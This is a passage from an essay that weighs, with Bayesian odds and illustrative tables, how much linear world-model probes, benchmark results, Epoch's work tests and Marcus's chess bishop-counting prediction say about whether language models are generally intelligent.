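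We should expect narrow agents to have partial world models too. *General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent can achieve many different goals, but *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a policy contains some information about its environment even if it is optimal for just one reward.

### How far a probe should shift the odds

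Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular language model is generally intelligent, which means odds of 1 to 9. Researchers then find an accurate linear world model of some domain in its activations. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(finding if generally intelligent) / P(finding if not)

Suppose the probability of the finding is 95% if the model is generally intelligent and 80% if it isn't. The second figure is high because Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT both have linear world models and can do nothing outside their one game or city. Researchers could even read the board from one-layer Othello networks that didn't use it. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds go from 1:9 to 1.19:9. The person's probability that the model is generally intelligent rises from 10% to about 11.7%.

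These numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact values. If only half of models without general intelligence had a linear world model, the chance of general intelligence would still rise only to 17%.

Failing to find a world model would change the chance of general intelligence more than finding one, because general intelligence seems to require a world model. With the original numbers, the chance would fall from 10% to 2.7%. But a search can fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, as in the first Othello study. If probes miss one in five of the world models that exist, a failed search lowers the chance only to 6.9%.

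The same finding can still be strong evidence against the view Ng was disputing, that language models only reproduce surface patterns. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a network trained on Othello keeps track of the board or learns only which moves tend to follow which. A probe might have a 95% chance of reading the owner of each disc almost perfectly if the network keeps track of the board, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the probe succeeds, the probability that the network keeps track of the board rises from 50% to 95%. Finding a map of the Earth would raise the probability less, because counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map.

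Someone can therefore be right that Othello-GPT was an important discovery and also right that it says very little about general intelligence.

### Findings that would count for more

A finding is stronger evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems rarely produce it. The table gives illustrative numbers for four findings, each starting from a 10% chance that the system is generally intelligent.

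| Finding | Probability if generally intelligent | Probability if not | New chance of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes can read a linear world model | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Editing it changes the output to match | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| The model uses it to answer new kinds of questions, without further training | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| The model does this in many unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones | 70% | 5% | 61% |

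These findings overlap, so one can't multiply their effects together. For example, a model that uses its world state to answer new questions must already have one.

Successful edits add little evidence of general intelligence because they also work in narrow networks such as Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT. Transfer to new tasks should count for more, since narrow networks have done much worse at it. One such network predicted orbits almost perfectly but couldn't be fine-tuned to predict the forces behind them. Several language models represented the layout of a word grid in their activations but mostly failed to apply a simple rule to it.

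The best internal evidence of reuse in large models probably comes from an experiment in which swapping "France" for "China" inside a Claude model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. No single-game network has shown this much reuse. But the questions were all about familiar facts, and such swaps worked in only 40% of trials at normal strength.

The last row of the table has the largest effect, as expected, because it is close to the definition of general intelligence. Researchers could also observe most of what it describes without a probe, by testing whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

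### Evidence from ability

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered working with Claude (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

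Claude could not have retrieved this proof from existing text, because no existing text contained it. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2025 claim that everything language models do is mimicry. The proof also distinguishes Claude from Othello-GPT far better than a linear probe could. But a mathematician took part, so the proof isn't evidence of what Claude can do alone. It also comes from a field where a computer can check exactly whether an argument works, which isn't possible in most fields. The proof doesn't show what representations Claude used to find it.

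Success on unfamiliar puzzles is closer to the definition of general intelligence than a linear world model is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, reports that the benchmark's creators called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

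Models look less capable when tested on ordinary work. For Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These look more like failures of judgement than gaps in knowledge about the world.

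After an earlier round of these tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) why benchmark scores can be so much better than performance at work. Many benchmarks measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than performance relative to people. They often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks.

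Peter Voss, who helped coin the term AGI, has proposed a test similar to Epoch's. In a passage that Marcus quotes, he suggests putting an AI with a college graduate's general education into a few randomly chosen remote jobs and seeing whether it can learn each one as well as a person with the same time and help. Epoch instead tested finished work in one organization. Epoch's standard is also demanding, since many intelligent people couldn't do a researcher's job without training, so failing to meet it is evidence against general intelligence, but not decisive evidence.

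Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" means that a system is much better than people at some things and much worse at others. The term fairly describes a model family that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't yet meet a research group's standard for ordinary work. Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent depends on how much unevenness the definition allows, which a probe can't determine.

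### Counting bishops after 37 moves

Some of Marcus's claims are too broad to test, but in 2023 he made a specific prediction. He conjectured that nobody could play chess with ChatGPT for, say, 37 moves, then pause to ask how many white bishops were left and get a reliable answer. He also doubted that it could explain what had happened to a pawn captured a few moves earlier. He allowed that the network might represent some state of the game, but not in a form it could use flexibly.

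The bishop question is well chosen because a list of moves doesn't state the answer. In standard notation, "Nxc4" shows that a knight captured something on the square c4, but not what it captured. To tell whether White has just lost a bishop, you have to know what was on c4, which may depend on a move from 20 turns earlier.

Nobody seems to have published this exact test for current models. The evidence supporting Marcus is from 2025 or earlier. Marcus reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. ChatGPT also moved a queen over a knight, although it could correctly explain that queens can't jump. Karvonen's networks kept track of nearly every chess piece, including the bishops, but they could only write moves, so nobody could ask them how many bishops were left.

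Language models have since become much better at some other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than 90% of their runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty. Half a year earlier, the best models could barely beat it. This is only indirect evidence that models can now answer Marcus's question, because a video game can display its current state, while his question requires the model to work out the state from past moves. Given what the strongest models can now do in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles, it would be surprising if they couldn't count the bishops, but that is an inference from other tasks.

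A model could count the bishops correctly by using a board represented in its activations, or by replaying the whole game in its written reasoning, listing the pieces after each move and counting the bishops at the end. The second method would still refute Marcus's prediction, since he asked only for a reliable answer, but it would be little evidence of a board in the activations. To test for one, researchers would have to make the model answer immediately. They could then remove one bishop from its internal board and see whether its count fell by one.
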